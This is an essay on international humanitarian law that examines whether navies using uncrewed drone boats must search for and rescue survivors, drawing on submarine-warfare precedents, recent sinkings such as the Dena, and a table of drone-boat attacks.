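A navy might accept that it could have helped safely but argue that helping would have made it lose the battle. The American handbook's rule for submarines allows this argument.

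A sensible argument for the rule is that a warship that has sunk one escort and is closing on the troopships behind it can't reasonably stop to rescue every crew. In many such cases the engagement has not ended, so the duty to search has not begun and the commander needs no special excuse.

Article 18 gives the argument little support once the engagement is over, because its 1949 wording left out the military interests mentioned in the 1907 treaty. The handbook's own chapter on enforcement also says that military necessity cannot justify violations and that nobody may excuse one "by invoking the need to win the war". "Military exigencies" must therefore mean something narrower than whatever helps the war effort.

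A defensible reading is that the mission excuses a rescue measure only if that measure would make a particular task, already under way, fail. If a navy is holding a second explosive boat to attack another warship twenty miles off, ordering the boat to stay with survivors could ruin that attack. If the boat has no other target and the navy wants it back to use next week, staying would use fuel and might mean losing the boat. It would be odd to call a rescue measure impossible because of such a modest loss.

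Article 18 also does not allow an attacker to refuse rescue just because the survivors might fight again, since it covers enemy survivors, most of whom would be fit to serve again after treatment. Other rules address that risk. The attacker may hold the survivors it picks up as prisoners, and under the American handbook's rules on neutrality, a neutral state must intern combatants whom its warships or military aircraft pick up outside neutral waters.

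### Lack of space or equipment

Article 18 does not require a craft with no deck space to take people aboard, however "possible" is read. But the article also sets other tasks, and whether each of them is possible has to be judged separately.

Under the American handbook, submarines must "search for and collect" survivors as far as military exigencies permit, but military aircraft need only "search for" them and should pass the location to a ship, aircraft or shore station that can help. An uncrewed boat that has a camera but no room for survivors is in much the same position as a patrol plane. Navies could apply the aircraft rule to it without waiting for a new treaty.

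A boat with room for only a few survivors raises a harder problem. A Corsair might carry five adults when there are seventy in the water. Under an obligation of means, being unable to rescue everyone doesn't excuse its owners from doing what they can. If they can choose whom to take, they should choose by medical need, the only basis the handbook allows for deciding whom to treat first. But a boat that leaves with five people can no longer watch the other sixty-five. Staying may save more lives if a ship is coming and no other craft can keep watch, but taking the five is better if another boat can. The operator must also consider whether seventy people trying to climb onto a seven-metre boat would capsize it.

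It is a separate question whether a navy may rely on a lack of equipment that results from its own choices, as the example of submarines might suggest.

### Distance and time

An attacker who fires from far away may be unable to collect survivors without delay, but a long journey does not always make rescue impossible.

Rescue was possible only if rescuers could have reached people while they were still alive. Barker's survival times are for people in the water. People in covered rafts can last much longer, often for days. A helicopter 150 nautical miles away, flying at 120 knots, needs 75 minutes plus the time to prepare. That is too late for people in the water in the Arctic, but probably in time for many in the Black Sea in summer. The attacker's nearest ship, a day's sailing away, may arrive too late for everyone in the water but in time for people in rafts, and it could also search for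 the dead.

Planners should be careful with survival tables. Barker notes that survival depends on a person's physical condition, and an operator cannot judge that from a camera picture. A party that stopped searching after six hours because the average swimmer would be dead could abandon people who were still alive.

Delay also makes the search harder. Suppose survivors drift at up to half a knot in an unknown direction. After six hours they could be anywhere within three nautical miles of the wreck, an area of about 28 square nautical miles. After twenty-four hours the radius is twelve nautical miles and the area is about 450 square nautical miles, sixteen times as large. An uncrewed boat that follows the survivors and sends their position every few minutes prevents most of this growth, so its presence in the first hours may decide whether rescue is possible the next day. A navy that recalls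 the boat and later says it could not find the survivors has contributed to that failure.

### Rescuers who are better placed

Demeyere and colleagues write that help from neutral vessels might be the best or only way to collect as many people as possible. The attacker still has the duty to rescue, and has to know enough about the other rescuers to rely on them, since the crew of a ship seen on radar may not know that anyone is in the water.

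Under the American handbook, a submarine must in some cases put a merchant ship's passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking it. Lifeboats count only if, in the existing sea and weather, land is close or another vessel is "in a position to take them on board". The rule was not written for survivors of a drone attack, but the same facts matter for them, including whether the other vessel is close enough, able to operate in that sea, and equipped to take people on board.

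A ship must also know about the survivors to rescue them. Under the 1974 treaty on safety at sea, as the handbook summarises it, a ship's master who receives information "from any source" that people are in distress must go to them if the ship is in a position to help. Their nationality and the cause of their distress make no difference. A message from the attacker can therefore be enough to oblige the master of a nearby merchant ship to help. Lawyers have not settled how far such treaties apply in wartime, but a neutral merchant ship has less reason than a warship to claim that the war releases it from this duty.

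Article 21 of the Second Geneva Convention gives special protection to vessels that answer an appeal for help or collect survivors on their own initiative. An attacker that makes the appeal should therefore tell the ship it will not attack, and make sure its other boats are also ordered not to attack the ship.

### What the San Remo Manual adds

Many naval lawyers would look next to the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo Manual, but it gives little help on what "possible" means. It was meant to cover developments since the previous such manual, in 1913, that treaties had mostly left out. The San Remo Manual notes in its introduction that the Second Geneva Convention already dealt with the wounded, sick and shipwrecked. Its part on protected people accordingly refers readers to the Convention and Additional Protocol I, and it has no search-and-collect rule of its own.

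Several of its paragraphs still matter after an uncrewed attack:

- Paragraph 13(g) defines a warship much as the Law of the Sea Convention does.
- Paragraph 43 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis.
- Paragraph 45 applies the same principles and rules to surface ships, submarines and aircraft.
- Paragraph 47(j) puts life rafts and lifeboats on the list of vessels exempt from attack.
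- Paragraph 160 lets the warring sides agree on an area of sea that is open only to humanitarian activity.

Paragraph 45 is the best argument for extending the rules to uncrewed vessels, because it is inconsistent with the idea that a new kind of craft has lighter duties. But it lists only three kinds of craft, and applying it to uncrewed boats, though natural, relies on analogy. The manual has no rule specific to uncrewed vessels, and it is still being revised.

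Paragraphs 43 and 47(j) are prohibitions, so an operator can always comply with them. Even one who can't rescue anyone can refrain from steering the second boat at a raft. The American handbook supports this, since it treats a crew taking to the lifeboats as a sign of surrender, after which the attack must stop. A policy of attacking without any means of rescue is not the same as an order that nobody shall survive, but a commander who chose craft that can't rescue anyone so that nobody would survive would be much closer to breaking paragraph 43.

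### A checklist, and three cases

A legal adviser will usually have a few minutes, a camera picture and an incomplete list of nearby ships. These questions separate the grounds for not helping survivors, so that a good reason for one omission does not excuse the others.

1. Is the engagement over? If not, what exactly is still going on, and when will someone check again?
2. How many people are in the water or in rafts, where are they, and how cold is the sea? Could a craft already there find out more?
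3. Which tasks can the party carry out now: searching, tracking, reporting, collecting, giving care?
4. For each task it can't carry out, what is the ground? If it is danger, who would be in danger, and what is the evidence?
5. If the ground is the mission, which task would fail, and would a delayed or smaller measure avoid that?
6. Who else could reach the survivors, and how soon? Do they know, and have they confirmed that they are going?
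7. Who made the decision, on what facts, and at what time will they review it?

**Enemy aircraft still overhead.** A navy has sunk a corvette with uncrewed boats. Its own frigate is forty nautical miles away, two hours at twenty knots, and two enemy strike aircraft are circling the wreck. The engagement may not be over, and even if it is, sending the frigate would put its crew at major risk. Holding it back is lawful under any of the wordings. The navy should still keep a surviving uncrewed boat near the rafts, since this puts no crew in danger. It can usually report the wreck's position too, because the enemy pilots already know it. The enemy also owes the survivors a duty, and its aircraft may be guiding its own rescuers, so the navy should find out before it fires on anything approaching the rafts. The aircraft will have to leave when they run short of fuel, and the adviser should ask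 for a review as soon as they do. Meanwhile, the frigate's captain could move closer while staying out of range.

**An expendable boat with a camera.** One explosive boat has hit its target and a second is circling among seventy survivors, sixty miles from land. The second boat has no room for survivors, but it can search for, count and track them, and its operators can report what they see through their headquarters. Danger to the boat is a poor excuse for leaving, because the navy built it to be destroyed. If another enemy warship is within reach, the commander may have a genuine mission reason to send the boat on, but must still report the survivors first. Otherwise, the boat should stay for as long as its fuel and radio link last. Because it carries a large explosive charge, it needs to keep its distance from the rafts, and its operators should tell approaching rescuers where it is and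 that it will not attack. If the navy wants to destroy it when its fuel runs low, the operators must first move the boat well away from anyone in the water.

If a neutral bulk carrier is ten nautical miles from the survivors, about fifty minutes at twelve knots, and the attacker's own nearest ship is a day away, the attacker has good reason to rely on the carrier, provided that its master knows about the survivors. The attacker should send their position and number directly or through a rescue centre, promise the carrier safe passage, and keep its own boats clear. Until the carrier arrives, any craft with a camera should keep tracking the people in the water. The adviser should keep reviewing the case after the master agrees to help, because a loaded bulk carrier may have a small crew and high sides that exhausted people can't climb, and in cold water fifty minutes will be too long for some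 of them. If the master refuses, or can take only part of the group, the attacker must look for the next nearest ship or aircraft and keep its own ship on the way.

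## Whether a vessel's lack of rescue equipment is an excuse

If a navy's boats have no room for survivors, it is because of what the navy chose to buy years earlier. If a court looks only at what the operators could do at the time, the navy can truthfully say that it took every measure open to it, and its duty becomes easier to meet as its boats become less capable. A navy could then end the hope of rescue that Sparrow and colleagues want to protect just by buying such boats, without anyone ever deciding to abandon a sailor.

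Governments argued over much the same problem a century ago, when the vessel with no room for survivors was the submarine.

### What the law asked of submarines

A surface warship that caught an enemy merchant ship could take the crew aboard before sinking it. A submarine had no room for them and was easy to sink on the surface. The governments that met between the wars declined to make an exception for submarines. Under a treaty of 1922, which never came into force, a submarine that could not capture a merchant ship according to the rules had to "desist", according to the text held by the National Library of New Zealand.

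The London Treaty of 1930 kept the idea, and the London Protocol of 1936 repeated its words. Submarines must follow the rules for surface vessels. No warship may sink a merchant ship until the passengers and crew are in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refuses to stop or resists a search. lagen.nu's *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (1936) lists 53 parties. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Down Went McGinty* (1932) describes a hypothetical submarine that has stopped and searched a merchant ship but cannot legally destroy it, because it has nowhere safe to put the people on board.

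A vessel that could not rescue a merchant ship's crew was therefore not allowed to sink the ship. The rule never protected warship crews, and a submarine may torpedo a warship without warning. The only protection for these crews is the duty to search for survivors after the attack.

On 12 September 1942 the German submarine U-156 torpedoed the British troopship *Laconia* in the Atlantic. Its crew then rescued survivors, which submarines supposedly could not do. A photograph in Lindsay's *Fire and Forget*, an article by a Royal Australian Navy officer, shows U-156 and another submarine, U-507, picking up survivors on 15 September. Allied aircraft attacked one of the rescuing submarines, and on 17 September Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, forbade all further rescue. The crews had helped despite their lack of space, and stopped because of the danger from the air.

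Dönitz had given a similar order in early 1940, which Harbin quotes in *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*. U-boat commanders were not to pick up survivors, and "Weather conditions and the distance to land play no part." Lindsay tells a present-day commander to weigh both the weather and the distance to land.

At Nuremberg in 1946, Dönitz's lawyers argued that a submarine's safety comes before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. According to TracesOfWar's transcript of the judgment, the judges replied that this might be so, but that a commander who cannot rescue may not sink a merchant vessel and should let it pass. They found that Dönitz had violated the Protocol, but did not find it proved that his 1942 order was to kill survivors.

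They also declined to base his ten-year sentence on breaches of submarine law. They cited a May 1940 British Admiralty order to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. They also cited a written statement by Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the US Pacific Fleet, that the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war.

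Harbin, an American naval lawyer, concludes that violating the Protocol became "an unpunishable offense" and that the trial had exposed the rule as impractical. The judgment supports a narrower conclusion. Both of the judges' reasons concern sinking ships without warning, which the Allies had also done, so punishing only one side would have been awkward. Harbin relies on another of Nimitz's answers, which the passage on the sentence does not mention. In it, Nimitz said that American submarines did not rescue enemy survivors if this meant "undue additional hazard" or kept them from their further mission. The judges never held that a lack of space aboard made the sinkings lawful.

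The American handbook's rule for submarines still repeats Nimitz's phrase, but the handbook adds the duty to report survivors, which does not appear in Nimitz's answer as Harbin quotes it.

A British military court tried Karl-Heinz Moehle, who had briefed U-boat commanders on the *Laconia* order. According to *United Kingdom v Moehle* (1946), an order not to rescue survivors because of the danger to the U-boat was legal, but an order to kill them was clearly illegal. The court's legal adviser said that a submarine commander had a duty to save lives after a sinking "if he can". So a commander who could not rescue a merchant ship's crew could be forbidden to sink the ship, yet excused from picking up the crew if he did.

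The merchant-ship rule matters for drone boats because they now attack cargo vessels as well as warships. The Protocol applies to any "warship, whether surface vessel or submarine", so a government that wants its uncrewed boat to count as a warship, and so have a right to attack, also brings the boat under the Protocol. With no room for the merchant vessel's crew and no other ship close by, the boat could sink the vessel only if it refused to stop, resisted a search or had lost its protection by helping the enemy's war effort. If the government calls the boat a weapon instead, the Protocol's wording applies less clearly, but the government would then have to explain why it may use an uncrewed boat for attacks it may not make with a crewed submarine.

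American practice is more permissive. According to Harbin, one of the handbook's exceptions applies when the enemy has integrated its merchant fleet into its war effort and obeying the Protocol would put the submarine in imminent danger or "preclude mission accomplishment". An uncrewed boat has no crew to endanger, so its owners would mostly have to argue that obeying would prevent it from completing its mission.

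### Who rescued the *Dena*'s crew

The sinking of the Iranian frigate *Dena* in March 2026 shows how the submarine rule works now. According to Associated Press' *The US attack on an Iranian warship did not violate international law* (2026), at least 87 people died and Sri Lanka rescued 32. Kraska (2026), in *The US Submarine Attack on the IRIS Dena Complied with the Law*, puts the number aboard at about 180, so about sixty more were probably lost at sea. When the Sri Lankan navy arrived, the frigate had sunk. The navy's spokesman described oil patches, life rafts and people floating in the water.

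It is less clear who raised the alarm. Sri Lanka's foreign minister told parliament that the navy had received a distress signal from the ship. An American official, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the United States had given Sri Lanka the ship's location after the strike, and the Heritage Foundation's *Submarine Warfare 101* credits the rescue to a notice from US Indo-Pacific Command. Both messages may well have been sent. But neither the Associated Press nor Kraska gives a time for the American one, and the timing matters because a notice that arrived after the rescuers had sailed would not have helped. Accounts also differ on the distance to shore, from Kraska's 19 nautical miles to about 40 in Parker's *US sank an Iranian warship and didn't rescue survivors* (2026).

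Lawyers disagreed about whether the United States met its duty to the survivors. USI of India's *Sinking of IRIS Dena and Rules* finds that firing and leaving without a search appears inconsistent with the Second Geneva Convention. Kraska, a professor at the US Naval War College, thinks the United States did meet its duty. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, told the Associated Press that the Americans should at least explain which measures they could have taken. Eugene Fidell, who teaches military law at Yale, thought they acted properly if they alerted the coastal authorities, but wanted to know whether the rescuers were close enough to help.

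Kraska and the Heritage Foundation defend the attack by arguing that a message to Sri Lanka was enough. Neither argues that the United States owed the survivors nothing because the submarine had no room, which is the argument that would interest a buyer of drone boats. Kraska quotes the ICRC's 2017 Commentary, which raises the question of a vessel's capacity for submarines "and even more so in the case of unmanned naval systems". The passage accepts that a submarine may not have to surface for a rescue it is ill-equipped to carry out, but it keeps the duty to consider other measures, such as a later alert. It gives uncrewed craft no wider excuse than submarines have.

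Leaving others to collect survivors is an old practice. After the British submarine *Conqueror* sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano* in 1982, Argentine and Chilean rescuers saved more than 700 people in what Kraska describes as eighteen-foot seas. The practice also burdens whoever carries out the rescue. *Belligerent Warships in Third States* (Opinio Juris, 2026) mentions reports that the United States told Sri Lanka not to send the *Dena*'s survivors home. Sri Lanka, which was outside the war, had rescued the crew of an enemy warship and was left with both the survivors and a diplomatic problem.

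### The case for the excuse

Sparrow and colleagues fairly present most of the good arguments for buying naval drone boats without rescue gear, and then respond to them.

Navies have used mines and torpedoes for well over a century, and cruise missiles for decades. None of these can rescue anyone, and Sparrow and colleagues know of no complaint about this. Many strike aircraft can do little for people in the water, and nobody considers this a moral failing in their designers. A Magura that runs into a ship and explodes is much like a slow torpedo. The lack of complaint about these older weapons suggests that the law does not require weapons to carry rescue equipment.

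The officer can add that a drone boat is a tool and has no duties of its own. Article 18 binds the people who fight, but it does not require every weapon they use to be able to carry out all their duties. An army must collect its wounded, for example, but its howitzers need not be able to carry them.

Carrying rafts makes a boat larger and more expensive, and probably slower and less reliable. On a boat as small as the Magura, a raft would take the place of explosive. An undersea vehicle that surfaces or signals to help survivors may lose its concealment for the rest of its mission. Sparrow and colleagues accept that this loss of military effectiveness can matter morally, because better weapons help a navy's own people to survive.

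Harbin's worry about submarines, that keeping impractical rules undermines respect for law in general, applies here too. The 1936 Protocol looks like a warning, because both sides in the Second World War were ignoring it within a few years. If states adopted a rule that every armed boat must carry rafts, and navies then quietly bought boats without them, the older duty to rescue might also lose some of its authority.

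The defence analyst Laird (2020) replied to Sparrow and colleagues in *The Coming of Unmanned Vessels to Maritime Warfare*. He doubted that anyone would design uncrewed surface vessels for rescue, except perhaps as an extra use for the supply craft that support landings. He expected uncrewed vessels to work in a network with crewed ships and thought their sensor data would be useful in a search. On that view, an uncrewed vessel's lack of rescue equipment mostly doesn't matter, because a crewed ship will be in the same network.

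### Where the weapons comparison fails

The comparison with torpedoes is close for a one-way boat, because nothing is left to equip once it has exploded. It is a poor one for a boat that fires a missile and then stays in the area, which is the main reason Sparrow and colleagues give for treating some uncrewed craft differently. Such a boat may spend hours near the people it has put in the water.

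They also argue that, until very recently, only a craft with a person aboard and in command could carry out a rescue. Nobody complained that a torpedo could not look for survivors, because no machine could. The lack of complaints about torpedoes is therefore weak evidence of what people would have thought about an uncrewed boat with cameras and a radio link.

The comparison also leaves out whoever launches the weapon. A ship or aircraft usually fired the torpedo, and any legal duty to survivors then fell on its crew. Sparrow and colleagues hold that even strike aircraft, which are on the list of weapons that never rescue, are morally obliged to report survivors to nearby ships when they can. Strike aircraft are probably the closest match to a drone boat that returns from its mission, and their example does not support the view that the boat's operators may simply leave.

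Mines are harder to reconcile with a duty to provide for rescue, because a mine can sink a ship weeks after the minelayer has left, with nobody from the attacking side nearby. Sparrow and colleagues consider the reply that navies laid mines near coasts and in straits, where rescuers were always close, but reject it because they doubt that rescuers were always there. They rightly concede that the history of mines and torpedoes gives little support to the idea that weapon designers already have a legal duty to provide for rescue. This counts against their boldest reading of Article 18.

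The argument that an uncrewed vessel is only a tool assumes that the navy has, or can call on, some other means of rescue. A howitzer can do without a stretcher because the army that owns it also has medics. Without them, the army could not explain how it means to collect its wounded. Sparrow and colleagues similarly argue that even if the real combatants are always human, those humans will need craft that can search if they send only uncrewed craft.

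Sparrow and colleagues argue that rules of war are meant to make armed forces do things they would rather not, so the fact that a rule makes a battle harder to win is no objection to it. They suggest that the duty to rescue people in the water may be stronger for an uncrewed craft than for a crewed ship, because no crew is at risk. They allow exceptions where losing the craft would endanger people elsewhere or sacrifice an important military capability. That is a sensible limit, though a navy short of boats will be tempted to classify all of them as important.

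### How far Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard get

Answering objections does not by itself show that navies must provide for rescue. Sparrow and colleagues offer several arguments that they must, some stronger than others.

The most direct way to argue that a lack of rescue equipment is no excuse is to read "all possible measures" widely, so that it covers choosing and designing craft that can help. Sparrow and colleagues claim only that this reading has some force, and only for persistent craft above a certain tonnage. Even that may be too generous, because the article begins "After each engagement", and a navy designs its boats years before any engagement. It is hard to see how a design choice made in 2024 could be one of the measures the article requires after a battle in 2026.

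Another argument depends on whether uncrewed craft are vessels. One person can do very little alone at sea, so the duty to rescue has in practice fallen on ships and their captains. Sparrow and George Lucas had argued earlier, in *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), that if some uncrewed craft are vessels, they have the same duty as other vessels, and their designers must make them able to perform it.

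Schmitt and Goddard thought it too early to say whether uncrewed craft are ships at all. Even if they are, being a vessel would give them the duty to rescue without requiring them to carry rescue equipment. Submarines are vessels bound by the same rules, yet neither the Commentary nor Kraska suggests that they must carry extra rafts for their enemies. Sparrow and colleagues correctly remark that regulations require crewed ships to carry life-saving equipment, but that equipment is mainly for the people aboard. A frigate can help its enemies because its designers had to provide for its own crew. When a navy removes the crew, it also removes the reason for the equipment, and no existing rule provides another.

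Sparrow and colleagues make a stronger case when they argue for a new obligation based on the same reasons as the old one. Uncrewed boats make war safer for the navy that uses them. If they also take away the chance of rescue, they make war more dangerous for enemy sailors and for neutral or civilian seafarers who end up in the water. People in the water threaten nobody, so military necessity cannot justify shifting the danger onto them.

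The strength of this excuse depends on what the navy would have used instead. If a coastal force replaces its missile battery with one-way drone boats, survivors are no worse off, because a missile would also have left them in the sea. But suppose a navy replaces a patrol ship with a drone boat that returns from its missions. The patrol ship could have lowered a boat and taken survivors aboard, so the navy's choice of equipment has deprived them of a chance of rescue.

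That comparison gives a better limit than tonnage does. Sparrow and colleagues give no figure for their "certain size", and they address their final recommendation to the designers of early uncrewed craft in general, with no size threshold. Size matters for carrying rafts and people, but much less for finding and reporting survivors, which a small boat with a decent camera can do. Most of the armed craft now in use are small, so a high threshold would miss nearly all of them. More useful questions are whether the craft survives its attack, whether it works far from its owner's crewed ships, and whether it does a job that a crewed ship used to do.

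On the second of these questions, Laird expected crewed and uncrewed vessels to operate together. In some navies they do, but Ukraine's uncrewed boats have attacked at long range with no crewed Ukrainian ship nearby. He was perhaps also too sceptical about rescue, since the American boat that picked up a helicopter crew was small and was not a supply ship.

The argument is less certain for undersea vehicles. Sparrow and colleagues suggest that more may be required of an uncrewed one than of a crewed submarine, because losing it would harm its owners less. That seems right for a cheap vehicle on its last mission. But the owners of a large long-range vehicle like the Orca would have something closer to a submarine commander's reason for keeping it silent until it has left the area.

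### Incapacity of the navy's own making

Philosophers often say that "ought implies can": nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. This seems to weaken the survivors' claim to rescue, because an operator whose boat rises only two feet above the waves and carries no raft cannot take seventy people aboard, and so has no duty to.

Sparrow and colleagues accept that the duty to rescue depends on capacity, and they use this to set their size limit, since larger craft can do more. The principle would undermine their position if capacity meant only what the finished craft can do. Designers could then reduce what they owe by building in less, and a boat with no camera, radio or raft would be beyond criticism. Sparrow and colleagues need to measure capacity by what a craft of that kind could have been built to do at a reasonable cost. They appear to mean this, because they treat large craft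 differently on the ground that these have space for rafts and people, and the space is there whether or not anyone has put rafts in it.

"Ought implies can" has to be applied to a particular person at a particular time. It excuses the operator, who cannot produce a raft on the night of the sinking, but not the ministry, which could have asked for a raft or budgeted for a rescue ship when it ordered the boat four years earlier. Sparrow and colleagues note that one might instead describe the operator as having a duty that cannot be fulfilled, or as breaching a duty with an excuse, but that neither description changes what happens to the survivors. The choice may matter to a court, though, because a state that has an excuse has still fallen short of its duty and may have to explain why.

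Ordinary morality is fairly clear that a man who gives away his money cannot then use his inability to pay as an excuse for not paying his debts. Similarly, under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state cannot plead force majeure, an irresistible event that makes a duty impossible to perform, if its own conduct caused the event. The parallel is imperfect because a navy relying on the word "possible" claims that it did everything Article 18 required, rather than pleading an excuse for a breach. Still, it would be strange if the law denied the excuse to a state that had disabled itself, then let that state reach the same result by interpreting its duty as requiring nothing. The London Protocol is a closer precedent because the states had this very situation in mind and required the submarine to hold its fire.

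Navies also differ in how far they caused their own inability to rescue survivors. Ukraine built drone boats to fight a much larger fleet. An armed group with a few explosive boats may never have owned anything that could rescue a crew. Neither gave up a means of rescue to avoid a duty. A wealthy navy that retires its patrol ships, buys uncrewed boats and sets nothing aside for survivors gave up the means it had, so "we had nothing to send" is a much weaker excuse from that navy than from the other two.

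A navy does not breach Article 18 by building boats that cannot rescue people, and by the time people are in the water it may be too late to do much. The navy has a chance to prepare for survivors when it decides to launch. When the commander in the corvette example sends the boats, the headquarters staff know that the target has a crew, that the boats cannot pick anyone up and that their own nearest ship is a day away. They can still move that ship closer, keep a boat back to watch the survivors, or find out which neutral vessels are in the area. If they do none of this, a later claim that nothing was possible rests partly on choices they made that week, and has little to do with how long ago the boats were designed.

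### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that "the law requires" uncrewed boats to help survivors may mean quite different things.

The case for reading existing law to require that the boat itself be able to rescue survivors is weak. Neither Article 18 nor the Commentary's passage on submarines requires this, and the long use of mines and torpedoes, which cannot rescue anyone, counts against it. Sparrow and colleagues propose the reading only with reservations. A legal adviser should not tell a procurement office that a drone boat without rafts is unlawful.

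They may mean that **existing law requires the navy to make other arrangements**. That claim is much better supported. Article 18 binds the party as a whole, and Lindsay writes that a commander's inability to help does not absolve higher headquarters or the state. Longworth and Dalman reach the same result for armed USVs by looking at how attacks are planned. Before an attack, planners must assess the target and the military advantage of hitting it, so they will foresee that people may end up in the water. This puts the attacker on notice to prepare for their rescue and care. Longworth and Dalman argue that an attacker that fails to prepare at least violates its duty to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, and may violate Article 18 itself.

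How much preparation the law requires is less settled. Even the defenders of the *Dena* attack agree that the attacker has to use what it has once the engagement is over, if only to send a message. Longworth and Dalman also want measures in place beforehand, but they cite no court that has held a state to this. Submarine practice doesn't offer them much support either, since Kraska accepts a prompt notice after the sinking. Their position is still the more convincing one for uncrewed boats. A submarine captain may have to hide before sending anything, but an operator ashore usually does not, and a navy that has planned an attack for days has hardly been diligent if nobody worked out whom to call. That preparation costs very little compared with a boat. Keeping a crewed ship within reach costs much more, and whether the law requires it depends on what else the navy has and how dangerous the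 area is.

Finally, they may mean that **new law should require rescue equipment**. Sparrow and colleagues make a moral argument for something close to this. They want governments to establish an expectation that uncrewed warcraft will have some capacity to help, and they want the designers of the early craft to provide it and publicise that they have done so, before habits form. Merchant shipping faces a similar question. Halog's *(No) Help in Sight* examines what unmanned ships can do to meet the peacetime duty to assist, while the International Maritime Organization works on its rules for such ships.

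A requirement of this sort would have a precedent. Since 1907 a Hague convention has required free-floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. States can therefore require a design feature in a naval weapon by treaty when they care enough about who gets hurt. The London Protocol's rule that a vessel which cannot rescue must not attack would be much harder to extend to attacks on enemy warships. Navies may now sink these without warning and are most unlikely to accept the restriction. The rule already applies to attacks on merchant ships, and states would only need to confirm that it covers attacks by uncrewed vessels.

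## What has happened to survivors of attacks by uncrewed boats

Uncrewed boats have hit enough ships and aircraft to give some idea of who rescues survivors. The table gives the same details for each of nine attacks. Much of the information comes from the warring sides, which have reasons to distort it, so the entries name the side when a fact depends on its account. The Houthis are the Yemeni armed group that has attacked shipping in the Red Sea. Statements in the last column about what an attacker could have done are inferences.

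| Attack | Uncrewed boats | People in danger | Who rescued them, and how soon | What the attacker did or could have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ivanovets*, Russian corvette, off Crimea, 1 February 2024 | Magura V5s, one-way | About 40 crew | Unclear | Ukraine filmed the sinking and could have reported any survivors on camera |
| *Caesar Kunikov*, Russian landing ship, off Crimea, 14 February 2024 | Magura V5s, one-way | 87 crew, Ukraine says | Russian forces tried and failed, Ukraine says | Ukraine could have promised not to attack rescuers |
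| *Sergey Kotov*, Russian patrol ship, near the Kerch Strait, 5 March 2024 | Magura V5s, one-way | About 65 crew, 7 of whom died, Ukraine says | 52 probably got off, Ukraine says; time unclear | Ukraine could have promised not to attack rescuers |
| *Tutor*, bulk carrier, Red Sea, 12 June 2024 | Houthi one-way boat | 22 crew, one lost in the engine room | A US Navy helicopter, after two days | The Houthis could have promised rescuers safe passage |
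| Russian fighter jet, eastern Black Sea, 2 May 2025 | Probably a Magura V7 with missiles | 2 aircrew, both in the sea | A civilian ship; time unclear | Ukraine could have alerted nearby shipping |
| *Magic Seas*, bulk carrier, Red Sea, 6 July 2025 | Houthi one-way boats, alongside gunmen in crewed boats | 22 aboard, who abandoned ship | A passing merchant ship, the same day | The Houthis say they let the crew leave |
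| *Eternity C*, bulk carrier, Red Sea, 7–9 July 2025 | Houthi one-way boats, alongside crewed speedboats | 25 aboard, at least 4 of whom died | Private teams saved 10, some after about two days | The Houthis picked up others and held them for months |
| *Kairos*, tanker, off Turkey, 28 November 2025 | Ukrainian Sea Babies, one-way | 25 crew | Turkish rescue boats, the same day | Ukraine could have alerted Turkey's rescue centre |
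| *Aframax Rio*, tanker, off Sochi, 6 October 2026 | Uncrewed boat or boats | 23 crew | Russian emergency crews, the same day, Russia says | Ukraine could have sent an alert, though the fire was visible from shore |

### Warships and aircraft in the Black Sea

Ukraine's military intelligence service claimed the three warship sinkings of early 2024 and released video that the boats had recorded. Russia's defence ministry did not confirm the losses at the time, so there are few other figures to compare with Ukraine's. The service reported that a Russian search for the crew of the *Caesar Kunikov* had failed, but that most of the *Sergey Kotov*'s crew had probably escaped. The *Kotov* report is easier to believe, since Ukraine gained nothing by reporting that Russian sailors had survived. The *Kunikov* report is more doubtful because a failed rescue makes an attack look more effective, and Ukrainian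 officers watching through a boat's camera could see little of what Russian ships and helicopters did in the following hours.

All three ships sank near Russian bases, close to Crimea or the Kerch Strait. Russian commanders probably knew where to look, so a Ukrainian message giving the position would have added little. But the uncrewed boats attacked in groups, and the captain of a Russian rescue vessel could not tell whether another was coming. A promise not to attack rescuers would have helped the survivors more, though it might have put Ukraine at a disadvantage, because Russian helicopters could have used the pause to hunt the remaining boats.

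Ukraine has since put missiles on its boats, and the people in the water now include aircrew. Longworth and Dalman trace these missile attacks to December 2024, when, by Ukraine's account, missiles from a Magura V5 brought down a pair of Russian Mi-8 helicopters. Ukrainian intelligence published a video with a recording of a pilot saying "I'm hit, I'm going down!" If Ukrainian operators heard him live, they knew within seconds that people were about to enter the sea, and roughly where. A remote attacker may therefore know more about survivors than its camera can show.

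On 2 May 2025 a Ukrainian boat shot down a fighter close to a Russian naval base in the eastern Black Sea. Both crew members came down in the water, and a civilian ship later rescued them. Another Russian fighter was reportedly shot down in the same kind of attack, in much the same waters, early the next day. Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that its crew had died. If he was right, the presence of a civilian ship could be the only reason the first crew survived and the second did not.

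The boat that fired the missile may have survived, but its operators could not have kept it beside the airmen for long so near an enemy base, because Russian aircraft would have been looking for it. The most useful thing the operators could have done was probably to broadcast the airmen's position on a distress frequency, where any ship close enough to help would have heard it.

### Merchant crews

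Most of the merchant sailors in the table never entered the water. A few hundred kilograms of explosive can sink a corvette in minutes, but a large cargo ship often stays afloat for hours or days. The boat that hit the *Tutor* flooded the engine room, where one sailor was working, and nobody found him. The other 21 stayed aboard the drifting ship for two days until a US Navy helicopter lifted them off. They survived because the ship took several days to sink and American warships were already in the Red Sea in response to the Houthi campaign.

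In the same campaign, an American helicopter crew rescued a badly injured sailor from the *Verbena*, a cargo ship with nowhere for a helicopter to land, according to Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Recognizes Navy Aircrew Bravery for At-Sea Rescues*. The pilot hovered about 20 feet up between two cargo cranes roughly 70 feet apart. One of the crew went down to the deck to guide the aircraft into position, and the helicopter then hoisted the sailor in a litter and took him to an allied warship for treatment. The *Verbena* is not in the table because it was hit by Houthi missiles, but an uncrewed boat can leave people with the same injuries. None of the boats in the table could have carried out a comparable rescue.

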